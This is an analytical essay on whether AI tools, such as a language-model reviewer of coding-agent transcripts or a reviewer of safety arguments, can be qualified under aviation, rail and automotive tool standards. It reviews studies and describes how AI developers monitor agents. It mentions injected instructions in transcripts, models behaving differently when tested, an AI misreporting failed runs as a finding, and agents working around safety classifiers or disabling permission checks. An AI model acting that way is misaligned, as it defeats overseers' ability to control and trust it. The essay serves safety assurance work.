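The clearest official statement on AI tools so far is one paragraph in a conference paper that EASA (2026) presented to the heads of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. EASA says a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

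This is close to DO-178C's existing trigger for tool qualification, but EASA applies it to AI tools in any organisation approved by an aviation authority, not only those that write flight software. The word "fully" excludes spot checks.

In the paper, EASA does not define the levels, and it wants each area of aviation to have its own risk-based filter for deciding which tools need qualification. The paper contributes to international discussion and has no legal force. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for each domain, and that AI systems for certification work were already on show in Cologne.

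The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 covers AI tools in more detail, with Annex C on how to classify and qualify them. ISO/IEC registered the project on 6 May 2024, and Part 1 had reached the committee draft stage by March 2026. ELISA still listed the specification as a draft in June. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period for Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) objects that the annex treats each AI output as correct or incorrect and then considers whether people would catch the incorrect ones. On that view, an accurate but incomplete list of hazards does not count as a malfunction. Siddique argues that such a list can still do harm, because engineers who start from a plausible list look less hard for what it leaves out. He would qualify the whole workflow, including who sees what and when, rather than the tool alone.

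If Siddique is right, the TD grade has a problem too. Engineers assign it assuming that the later check works as well with the AI tool as without it, but the tool's output may weaken that check. Siddique uses a mathematical model with values he chose for illustration, so he identifies a risk but doesn't show how large it is.

The rail industry has taken a more modest approach. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces an April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The amendment adds guidance but no new technical requirements. National committees had until 26 June 2026 to respond, and the listing gives April 2027 as the publication date.

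Even so, the draft corrects a misreading of EN 50716, which has a table of design techniques that is restrictive about machine learning. Some readers had applied the table to tools. The draft states that the table covers the design of software that runs on the railway and does not directly apply to support tools. AI can be part of a tool in any of the classes T1 to T3, and one of the draft's examples of generative AI is comparing test results with expected results, which is an assessor's job.

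The draft also covers tools that change while people are using them, as cloud services often do. It advises users to consider recording the versions of any models and data the tool relies on, and keeping local copies so they can reproduce results later. It notes that this may require the vendor's cooperation. A company that rents the model behind its transcript reviewer may be unable to keep a copy, and can record the version only if the vendor discloses it.

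Car makers will wait longer for updated tool rules. The third edition of ISO 26262's Part 8, which contains them, was still a working draft when its comment period closed on 3 March 2026, according to ISO. The draft still covers confidence in software tools. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would not appear before 2027.

### A human check in the meantime

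Until the standards change, many people in the field want a person to check what AI tools produce. In *AI-Based Tooling*, presented at the ELISA workshop in June, Charrier (2026) said, "Until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop." Charrier works for Wind River, which sells operating systems for aircraft and other safety-critical equipment. His main objection is that AI results are probabilistic, whereas a qualified tool is expected to be predictable. He also doubted whether anyone could explain an AI tool's decisions or estimate its rates of false positives and false negatives. His doubt about error rates goes too far, since Mohl and colleagues did estimate them.

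NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, an undated page in the agency's software handbook, encourages the use of AI tools to find defects but makes assurance staff responsible for validating their results. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) also describes a hazard analysis tool whose instructions require it to recommend review by a domain expert and forbid it to present its work as ready for certification.

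Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, vary the amount of checking with how a language model is used. They grade the model's autonomy from 0 (it helps a person who stays in control) to 3 (people use its output without review), and its impact on the engineered system as low, medium or high. They combine the two grades into four levels of risk. At medium risk, which includes drafting requirements and test cases, they consider it crucial that a person confirms the output. At high risk, which covers autonomous models whose output directly affects verification results, they call for comprehensive validation, a fallback, and human oversight that remains possible at all times. An AI transcript reviewer whose verdicts go straight into a safety case is high risk.

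None of this qualifies an AI tool. A human check exempts the tool from qualification, and under EASA's wording only if the check is full and independent. "A human in the loop" can mean much less, such as an engineer who skims a summary and approves it. For the transcript reviewer, a full check means reading all 1,000 transcripts. For a drafted hazard analysis, it includes looking for hazards the draft left out, which is close to redoing the analysis.

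## Whether a language model can meet the assumptions behind qualification

Having a person check everything avoids qualification, so it leaves open whether a language model could ever pass. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, describes DO-330's qualification levels as "currently not feasible for LLMs". (Seres works for Astra Labs, which offers a language-model product for checking engineering data.) Charrier's complaint that AI results are probabilistic is part of a longer argument for the same view, which has five premises:

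1. A language model's output varies from run to run.
2. Nobody can write down everything the model should do.
3. Passing some tests says little about other inputs.
4. Nobody can review the model's inner workings.
5. The model can change without its user doing anything.

A premise can be true and still matter only at the stricter tool qualification levels.

### Output that varies between runs

DO-330's provision on determinism applies even at TQL-5. It originated in DO-178B, which allowed applicants to qualify only tools that gave the same output for the same input in the same environment.

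A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the user sets a parameter called temperature to zero, the software takes the most probable token every time. The same input should then produce the same output, provided the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are unchanged.

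A rented language model may give different answers to the same input. Computers round their results, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A provider that processes many customers' requests together may add numbers in a different order when the service is busy. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. A company that runs the model on its own machines, with fixed software and fixed batches, can remove this source of variation.

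A language model may not have to be deterministic in the strict sense. In an order to its certification staff, the FAA (2003) called the strict reading of determinism "often too restrictive" and allowed a tool's output to vary if the applicant showed that every possible variation was correct. Its example was a drawing tool that stored the same diagram in a different order each time. The looser reading excluded tools that affect the program on the aircraft, but a transcript reviewer does not do that. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) have since replaced the order, so it has no force today and only shows how the regulator once reasoned.

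On that reading, a reviewer may explain its verdict in different words each time, but it must not answer "rule broken" on one run and "rule kept" on the next, because one of those verdicts is wrong.

Determinism in the strict sense is hard to demonstrate for conventional tools too. A later FAA research report on development tools found that people in the industry did not know how to demonstrate it, and concluded that the requirement was "not realistically testable". Rapita Systems' *Our certification authorities are never satisfied with the evidence provided* points out that nobody can demonstrate determinism, as DO-178C defines it, for multicore processors either. Regulators wrote separate guidance for those processors.

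Repeatable output can also be wrong every time. For example, a reviewer that passes every transcript is deterministic but misses every violation. Suppose that one transcript contains a violation which the reviewer flags in seven runs out of ten. Fixing the settings makes the reviewer flag it always or never, and if it is never, rerunning won't reveal the miss. If the company keeps the randomness, it can run the reviewer three times and act on any flag, which catches this violation 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). This also produces more false alarms, since a clean transcript with a 16% chance of being flagged on each run has a 41% chance of being flagged at least once in three runs. Rerunning also doesn't help with violations that the reviewer misses on every run.

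Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) give an example of consistent error in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*. They used three wordings to ask an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o how stress affects the time that nuclear plant operators take to complete control room actions. All three answers said that stress slows operators down, and none mentioned that some acute stress speeds them up and causes more errors. A user who did not already know this would have found the agreement between the answers reassuring.

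### Writing down what the tool should do

*FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2018) explains that a tool's operational requirements have to cover the whole process that the tool replaces. For the transcript reviewer, that process is a person reading a transcript and deciding whether the agent used a password that nobody gave it. The answer is unclear if the agent guesses "admin", runs an old script that contains a password, or opens a password file without using the contents. Staff would settle such cases by judgement, and nobody could list them all in advance.

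But the staff never had a complete specification either, and the tool only has to match the process it replaces, including its judgement calls. Pothon says the operational requirements need only cover the functions the user relies on. The FAA order also called on applicants to analyse what a checking tool would not do and how they would compensate for it. So the company could write down the rule, attach a few dozen decided cases, and have people read any transcript the reviewer labels unclear.

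The reviewer will still get some apparently clear cases wrong, so the company might require it to flag at least 90% of violations in transcripts of a stated kind, and turn that into a test with a pass mark. (How large a test, and how high a mark, are questions of statistical estimation.)

DO-330 is hard to apply to a language model because it treats each test case as something the tool passes or fails. When a conventional checker fails a case, someone finds the cause, then fixes it or records it as a known problem, and the applicant works out whether the problem matters. An engineer who knows that a checker ignores one kind of file can inspect those files by hand. A language-model reviewer that misses 14 of 200 test violations meets the 90% requirement, but the known problem is only that it misses some violations, so an engineer can't tell which transcripts to read again.

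At TQL-4, the requirements must describe every function of the tool, so incomplete requirements become a much bigger obstacle. The developer of a conventional checker can list its functions. A general language model can also translate, write poetry and carry out instructions that it finds in a document, and nobody could list everything it can do.

The last of those abilities causes trouble even at TQL-5. Transcripts contain text the agent wrote and text from files it opened. Some of it could read like an instruction or an official ruling, such as "the security team has approved this login", and the reviewer might act on it. In a 2003 order, the FAA told applicants to ensure that a checking tool's unused features had no adverse effect on the features in use. The company might be able to switch off those features in a conventional tool. But a language model uses the same ability to follow stray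 instructions as it uses to follow the company's, so there is no separate feature to disable. The company can plant sentences like the login example in test transcripts and count how often the reviewer acts on them, but it cannot show that the reviewer never will.

### From tested inputs to untested ones

A checker that rejects any line of source code longer than 80 characters contains a comparison that sends all such lines down the same branch. If the checker rejects an 81-character line, the engineer can expect it to reject a 95-character line too. Testers call such a group of inputs an equivalence class. They test one or two members and the values on either side of the boundary, and rely on the program's structure to infer that the other members will be handled the same way. At TQL-5 the engineer may never see the branch, but can safely guess that it exists. According to Pothon, DO-330's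 guidance on code generators applies the same idea by allowing tests on equivalent classes of input files to replace tests on each new version of the software.

"Transcripts in which the agent uses a stray password" is also a class to a person, but a language model has no branch that corresponds to it. The model calculates its verdict from the whole transcript, so the wording, the length and the position of the violation can all change the result. Seres warns that models can lose information depending on where it sits in a long input, and some transcripts are as long as a novel. A reviewer that catches a violation on page 3 may therefore miss the same violation on page 300.

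Lybeck and colleagues also asked their assistant three differently worded questions about the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy common in nuclear plants. It gave 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. The spread is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording, because the researchers asked all three questions in one conversation and some of the variation may have been random. More seriously, none of the answers mentioned temperature, although the alloy's stiffness falls to 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000°F. Yet the assistant named temperature when the researchers asked what mattered most in determining the figure. A tester who had asked only that question would have concluded that the assistant handled temperature properly.

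Instead of relying on classes, the company can test the reviewer on a random sample of the transcripts it will read in use. A good result supports a claim about the share of the reviewer's verdicts that are right, but not about any particular verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that this kind of testing assumes that the sample is random and matches real use, that the verdicts used to score the reviewer are correct, and that the future resembles the past. The last assumption fails if the coding agent changes, or if the reviewer is a model that acts differently when tested.

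Testing also provides only limited evidence of reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby note that after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about even. The same holds for verdicts. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, then after *n* correct verdicts in a row, the chance that the next *m* are all correct is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is close to a half when *m* equals *n*. Testing alone would take about 115,000 years to support the rate that aviation expects for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours.

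Aviation gets around this by using knowledge of the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, someone who is already 95% confident that a system contains no faults can extrapolate from *n* hours of testing without failure to about 10*n* hours. They consider it currently infeasible to understand machine learning systems well enough to have that confidence, so tests of a language model don't support the same extrapolation.

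An AI transcript reviewer does not need a failure rate close to one in a billion. Mohl and colleagues' calculation assumed that human readers catch 80% of violations. If that is realistic, an AI reviewer that also catches 80% would match the people it replaced on that measure. Tests of ordinary size can check a rate like this.

### Inner workings that nobody can review

Language models are opaque, but this makes no difference at TQL-5, where qualification takes a black-box approach. Opaque tools also existed before language models. The FAA research report found that vendors sold most commercial development tools as black boxes, and that qualifying them under DO-178B's stricter rules for development tools might be nearly impossible. People in the industry told the researchers that several certified projects had used such tools without qualifying them.

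A language model's opacity matters from TQL-3 upwards. In the argument that Holloway and Graydon reconstructed for the FAA, a TQL-3 tool needs evidence that its algorithms are accurate and that its source code complies with detailed requirements and traces back to them. A language model might do well on the objective that tests execute every statement of the source code, because the program that runs it consists largely of repeated matrix multiplication and a single transcript would exercise most of it. But this would show almost nothing, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights. Nobody can identify the weights that implement the password rule, so tracing fails and there is no longer a reason to examine the code.

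TQL-4 requires detail about the tool's architecture, but not its source code. For commercial tools, Pothon has the customer define the need, install the tool and validate it, while the vendor designs it and does most of the testing. A model provider would have to agree to the vendor's role. DO-330 also lets applicants supply missing data themselves. A company using a model with public weights could describe its architecture layer by layer, but nobody could learn from that description what the model does with a transcript.

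### What exactly the company would qualify

The name of a model does not identify a tool, because the same model with a different prompt may give different verdicts. The company would have to fix everything that can affect a verdict:

| Part of the configuration | What the company fixes | What reopens the qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version of the weights, and the software and hardware that run them | Any new version; new hardware or software calls for at least a repeat of the tests |
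| Prompt | The full text, including any examples | Any edit, however small |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limits, the number of runs and the rule for combining them | Any change |
| Retrieval data | Documents that the tool looks up, such as a list of passwords the agent may use | A new kind of document or a new format, but not routine entries if the tests covered lists like it |
| Surrounding code | The programs that split long transcripts, call the model and extract the verdict | Any change to what the model reads or how the verdict comes out, but not a new logo on the report page |
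| Permitted inputs | The agents, tasks, languages and transcript lengths that the reviewer may handle | Any input outside the range, even if the tool is the same |

After any change to the model or its prompt, the company has to rerun the full set of tests, because nobody can tell in advance which results the change will affect. With conventional software, an engineer can usually compare the two versions, find the lines that differ and retest only what depends on them. But a new model version may alter every weight, and even a one-word edit to the prompt can affect the whole calculation.

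Rerunning the test after a prompt edit takes only computing time, because the correct verdicts on the test transcripts have not changed. But if the company tries 20 prompts on the same transcripts and keeps the best, it has partly fitted the prompt to the test, and that prompt's score will probably be too high. The company therefore needs to run the final check on transcripts it did not use to choose the prompt.

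The change in the last row of the table is easy to overlook and probably requires the most work. When the company upgrades its coding agent, the new agent may explain itself less, use different commands or work for longer. The old test transcripts then no longer represent what the reviewer reads, even though the reviewer itself hasn't changed, so people have to read and judge new ones.

### When the provider changes the model

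A company controls every row of the table if it holds its own copy of the weights, but depends on the provider for the first row if it rents the model.

If the provider retires the model, verdicts already in the safety case remain valid because a qualified tool produced them, but nobody can rerun the tool to investigate a doubtful verdict. Before the retirement date, the company has to qualify a replacement and should run both models on the same transcripts to see where they disagree. It will have to do this again each time a model is retired.

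A silent update is worse, because the company keeps citing a qualification that no longer applies. It can guard against this by rerunning a fixed set of transcripts at regular intervals and comparing the results. If the output is repeatable, any difference in the text is a sign that something has changed. Otherwise, the company can compare only the catch rates, and it might mistake a drop from 70 catches in 100 to 66 for ordinary variation. Even a perfect match doesn't rule out an update, because the update could affect only transcripts unlike those in the fixed set.

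When a check reveals that the model has changed, every verdict since the last clean check is in doubt. A company that checks monthly could have a month of transcripts to review again. A contract that guarantees a fixed model version and notice of any change would help more than frequent checking, if the provider will sign one.

### How much of the argument stands

The case against qualifying a general language model at high rigour is sound. TQL-4 and stricter levels require a complete list of the tool's functions, which nobody can write for such a model. Nobody can trace its behaviour to requirements either, as TQL-3 and stricter levels demand. More testing cannot replace the missing design evidence, because claims of very low failure rates depend on that evidence.

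Some of the premises are a problem only if a company qualifies the tool carelessly, by naming a model but not the version or the prompt, treating one caught violation as proof that the reviewer will catch all similar ones, or writing requirements as though the reviewer never made mistakes. The company can avoid all of these errors at TQL-5, although it may have to run the model in-house to keep it from changing.

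Variation between runs is a poor reason to refuse qualification. A company can often remove it, and the variation that matters is a change in the tool's verdict, which should already be counted as an error under the requirement. Opacity does not bar a tool from TQL-5 either.

Seres is therefore right about the stricter levels but too pessimistic about TQL-5. The company could seek credit for replacing the people who read one kind of transcript with a frozen reviewer that has a stated error rate. It would still have to run the decoy exercise for work that warranted aviation's level A or B. An authority might refuse even this limited credit, because the reviewer misses things for reasons nobody can explain and might follow an instruction in the transcript it is judging. NASA currently advises its projects to limit AI to applications that are not safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority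 has approved a documented safety case for the AI and controls on its risks.

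## How well language models write and review safety arguments

A transcript reviewer needs a stated error rate to receive even limited credit. An AI tool that writes or reviews safety arguments needs one too, but its error rate is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of a safety argument's flaws, whereas people can count password violations. Researchers have mostly measured something easier, such as how closely a model's output resembles a person's.

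### What NASA's survey found

Eight of the 14 works that Graydon and Lehman surveyed for NASA included a study of whether the proposed use worked. These studies used three kinds of test.

Four studies quizzed the model. One asked 13 knowledge questions, such as how many kinds of element a goal structure has, and set six short exercises. A goal structure is a safety argument drawn as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers to such questions are in online manuals, and they object that a safety argument is more than a tree diagram. Someone can know every rule of the notation and still draw a well-formed tree for a false claim.

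Six works tested whether a model could reproduce something people had written, such as part of an argument or a list of defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument). The examples came from academic papers older than the models' training cut-off, so a model might have been repeating its training data (contamination). They were also toy examples that omit much of what real safety assurance involves. A real aviation case, for instance, has to address everything that DO-178C and the standards on system safety assessment require.

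The remaining kind of test compares models or prompts with one another. This helps a developer choose between them, but the best of four models may still be inadequate.

Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence of an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any field, and that the tools remained "experimental". Their conclusion is about the tests and leaves open how good the models are, so most of the criticism still applies when the models improve. Contamination gets worse, because each new model may have been trained on more of the published safety cases.

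### Finding objections to an argument

Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, came closest to measuring a miss rate. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the claims from two assurance cases, one at a time, and asked it for defeaters. The larger case, with 61 claims and 103 known defeaters, concerns the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The other, with six claims and 20 known defeaters, is a fragment about whether a small drone has enough battery charge for its mission. The model got no worked examples and no information about either system.

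Two researchers compared the model's answers with the known defeaters. In both cases the model fully matched more than half of the defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17, or fewer than 15%.

Contamination might explain the collider result, because that case was already in print. It is a poor explanation for the drone result, because the team had only recently written the fragment and one of its members had supplied the defeaters independently. The miss rate could be close to half if partial matches were not counted as successes.

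GPT-3.5 struggled in particular with defeaters that question an unstated assumption. One claim in the collider case relies on a 10 MHz signal, and the human analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might give a false indication. GPT-3.5 did not question the choice of signal. This is a serious weakness in a reviewer, because whoever wrote the argument probably made the same assumption.

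When the researchers asked for more defeaters in the drone case, the model produced five reasonable ones that the human list lacked. One was that the drone might have to dodge attacking birds, which does happen. The human list therefore covered at most 20 of 25 reasonable defeaters, or 80%. Replication tests miss this kind of human error because they use the human list as the answer key, so the human list always gets a perfect score.

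The model also made redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as defeaters about budget constraints, but Gohar and Lutz do not say how many. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives better figures, though the share of suggestions that count as useful depends on the measure. Three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters that a language model had generated. About 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair, and about 52% gave concrete details of what the problem was, where it was and why it mattered. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and adopted about 32% of its suggestions.

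In the same user study, about 23% of the defeaters were found only by people and about 30% only by the model. If both figures are shares of one pooled list, the model alone would have missed about 23% of the list and people alone about 30%. Neither figure includes defeaters that both missed. This is decent evidence for using the tool alongside a human search, and Viger proposes nothing more than that. He argues that an invented defeater makes engineers too cautious but does not give them false confidence. His argument holds only while people keep searching for themselves.

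### Drafting hazard analyses and safety cases

These experiments are also relevant to hazard analysis. Graydon and Lehman observe that some published defeaters are really failure conditions, such as a loss of power, and all five of the model's additions to the drone case could appear in a hazard analysis. Gohar and Lutz cite a study by Diemert and Weber, which reported that ChatGPT was effective at hazard analysis and could assist human analysts. A claim like this can mean very different things, as Viger's three figures show. Even a high share of useful suggestions is weak evidence that a model is effective at hazard analysis, because it doesn't measure how many hazards are missing from the list.

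Drafting a whole safety case is a bigger job. Odu, Belle and Wang, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, wrote one by hand for the part of Baidu's self-driving system that predicts where other road users will go. They then had GPT-4o try to recreate it, five times in each of two conditions. In one condition the model received an argument template, a worked example, rules for the notation and information about the system. In the other it received little more than a request for a safety case. The scores run from 0 to 1:

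| Measure of similarity to the human version | With expert material | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.21 |

The expert material, which included what the researchers had produced while writing their own version, accounted for nearly all the difference. People had already identified the hazards and derived the safety requirements, so the model mostly had to arrange the results in the right format. Graydon and Lehman doubt that this saves much, because people still have to do the thinking, which is the hard part.

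The human version is also a doubtful standard. It has 38 elements, and nobody who developed Apollo had reviewed it. It includes an assumption that the component had shown no erroneous behaviour in operation, whereas a real safety case would have to cite the records. Even with a better standard, similarity would be a poor measure of safety. A draft could closely resemble the human version but leave out one of the researchers' four safety goals, such as preventing collisions at intersections.

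*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The models could follow argument templates but had trouble with some of the template-specific relationships, and the researchers judged them inferior to human experts.

### Reviewing a finished argument

Yu and colleagues tested review directly by having GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each review four published assurance cases. The models applied four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the links from claims to evidence, whether the structure is valid, whether the wording is complete and unambiguous, and whether the argument is convincing. The researchers used three styles of prompt and ran each combination of model, case, criterion and prompt style five times,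 which produced 960 reviews.

With no answer key, one of the researchers graded every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, using guidelines agreed with a colleague. DeepSeek-R1 got the best average, 1.95, when its prompt included step-by-step instructions and a worked example. GPT-4o got the worst, 3.59, with a bare prompt. These grades can't replace a miss rate, because a review can score well on all three criteria and still miss the worst fault in the argument.

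The models also rated the cases themselves, and their ratings hardly agreed. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the 12 combinations of criterion and prompt, kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine of the 12 values were negative. Most ratings fell near the middle of the scale, where chance agreement is common, which can lower kappa. If a company relied on one model's rating to judge a safety case, the verdict could depend largely on which model it had picked.

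Two of the cases happened to contain known faults. The safety case for a pump that gives patients painkillers uses some labels twice and contains unsupported claims, including one that the design mitigates "overinfusion". DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both flagged that claim, but Gemini also flagged a supported claim with the same label. All four models consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels. They did worse with unsupported claims and sometimes missed every one. An unsupported claim is about the most basic fault a safety case can have. Yu and colleagues could have counted how often each model missed one, but they report this only as a general observation.

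The test itself caused some of the false alarms. The models flagged references to outside documents they hadn't been given, whereas a human reviewer would have asked for the documents.

### What stronger models change

The models in these experiments are now far behind the best available, and newer ones can beat experts on tasks with clear scoring. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception. The agents' best methods scored higher than those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks.

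Models have improved most at well-defined checks, such as finding duplicate labels and unsupported claims, so the earlier misses do not show a limit on current models. GPT-3.5's miss rate is out of date for the same reason. Graydon and Lehman also expected models to struggle with edge cases because they reproduce patterns from their training data without grasping principles, but that prediction has not held up well. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) note that AI is now solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics at a remarkable rate.

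Progress on open-ended work is less even. Hall and Myers found that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. This resembles GPT-3.5's trouble with unstated assumptions, since both tasks involve noticing a question that nobody has asked. In Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), frontier models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, and their best attempts achieved 15% of its gains.

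The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which is closer to safety analysis than a benchmark with a single right answer is. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including writing short research reports and designing experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get and made one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

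One of the errors would be dangerous in a safety case. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In the password example, a coding agent that ran out of budget before it came across a password would appear to have left the password alone, and an AI tool that made the same mistake would count the broken test as evidence of safety.

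In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a company using the index to choose a model to review safety arguments would have missed this difference. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

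The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This bias matters if a company uses the same model to draft a safety argument and to review it. A stronger model may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse.

Epoch's results come from one organisation that graded a few of its own tasks, none of them about safety. They may also go out of date quickly. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in under a month.

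### What a study would need to measure

A study that could support qualification would test the tool on realistic safety cases with known faults and count the faults it misses. It would also give human reviewers the same test.

A realistic study should use a full-sized safety case with its supporting documents. The cases Yu and colleagues used have between 24 and 76 elements. The case should also be unpublished, so that the model cannot have seen it in training. Companies seldom release their safety cases, so the study would need help from a company or regulator that holds some.

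Experts could plant the faults, for example by deleting a hazard or by citing a test report for an older version of the software. Faults could also come from early drafts, which contain real mistakes that later reviewers found and corrected. The faults should include unstated assumptions, and large parts of the case should be sound so that researchers can count false alarms. Otherwise a tool could score well by objecting to everything. Some of the drafts should come from the tool itself, to show whether it reviews its own work less strictly.

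A larger sample of faults gives a more precise estimate of a tool's miss rate. If a tool misses 3 faults out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 3% to 38%. With 30 misses out of 200, it runs from about 10% to 21%. Even with the larger sample, an overall rate can hide the fact that a tool misses every fault of an important kind. Suppose that 20 of the 200 faults are unstated assumptions, and the tool misses all 20 of them and only 10 of the others. Its overall miss rate is still 15%. The study should therefore report the miss rate for each kind of fault separately.

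For the human baseline, Graydon and Lehman suggest a comparison that is easy to forget. If a model is useful because it has absorbed common defeaters, a printed checklist of them might help people just as much. The study would then have four groups:

- reviewers working alone;
- reviewers with a checklist;
- reviewers with the AI tool;
- the AI tool alone.

The first two groups, and anyone who decides which faults are real, must not see the tool's output. In a trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), 50 practitioners went along with an AI agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of analytical decisions.

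If the tool alone catches at least as many faults of each kind as reviewers alone, a company has grounds to replace a human review with the tool. If the tool alone falls short but reviewers catch more faults with it than without it, the company has grounds to give it to its reviewers, but not to drop the human review. A tool that drafts hazard analyses should instead be judged by how many known hazards are still missing after engineers have corrected the draft.

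## How AI developers use models to assess models

AI developers already publish safety conclusions that depend on AI assessors. Many of these conclusions appear in system cards, the reports that developers release with new models. Others are about the AI agents that a developer's own staff use and that AI monitors watch for misbehaviour. Developers check these assessors in several ways, and some checks reveal much more than others about what an assessor misses.

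### Simulated conversations and the models that grade them

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI models to test another model. A researcher writes a few sentences, called a seed, describing a situation worth testing. An auditor model then simulates everyone and everything the tested model interacts with, writing the user's messages and inventing the results of commands. A judge model then grades the transcript against a marking guide. According to Anthropic's description at launch, people then read the most worrying transcripts.

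In the password example, the seed might be that the coding agent comes across a colleague's password while fixing a bug. Like the judge, the auditor can fail. If the auditor invents a situation that gives the agent no reason to log in, the agent leaves the password alone, and the judge correctly passes a run that did not test whether the agent would use the password.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alignment means, roughly, that a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's main automated audit does the same kind of testing on a large scale. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, which summarises the method used for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with scores on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour.

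Developers base prominent claims on these scores. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the audit. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that the model showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5.

Comparisons like these can be reliable even if the judge is mediocre. If the judge misses three in ten violations whichever model it grades, it will still rank the models correctly. The ranking fails if a newer model misbehaves in subtler ways, because the judge will then miss more of its violations and the newer model will look better than it is.

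Anthropic does not always accept simulated evidence. In a test of how well models run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the people the model tried to influence were simulated.

### Monitors that read agents' work

OpenAI runs a system very similar to the transcript reviewer on the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agents' commands and written reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. According to Blockchain News, the system covered more than 99.9% of the traffic and finished each review within 30 minutes.

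OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that by late October had four automated layers ahead of any human response: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Layering saves money, but misses can accumulate. If each layer saw only what the previous one had flagged, four layers that each caught 90% of the violations they saw would together catch about 66%, assuming their misses were unrelated.

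Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports, based on monitoring of this kind, that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That figure counts only the cases Anthropic caught, so if the monitoring catches one case in five, the true share could be five times as high.

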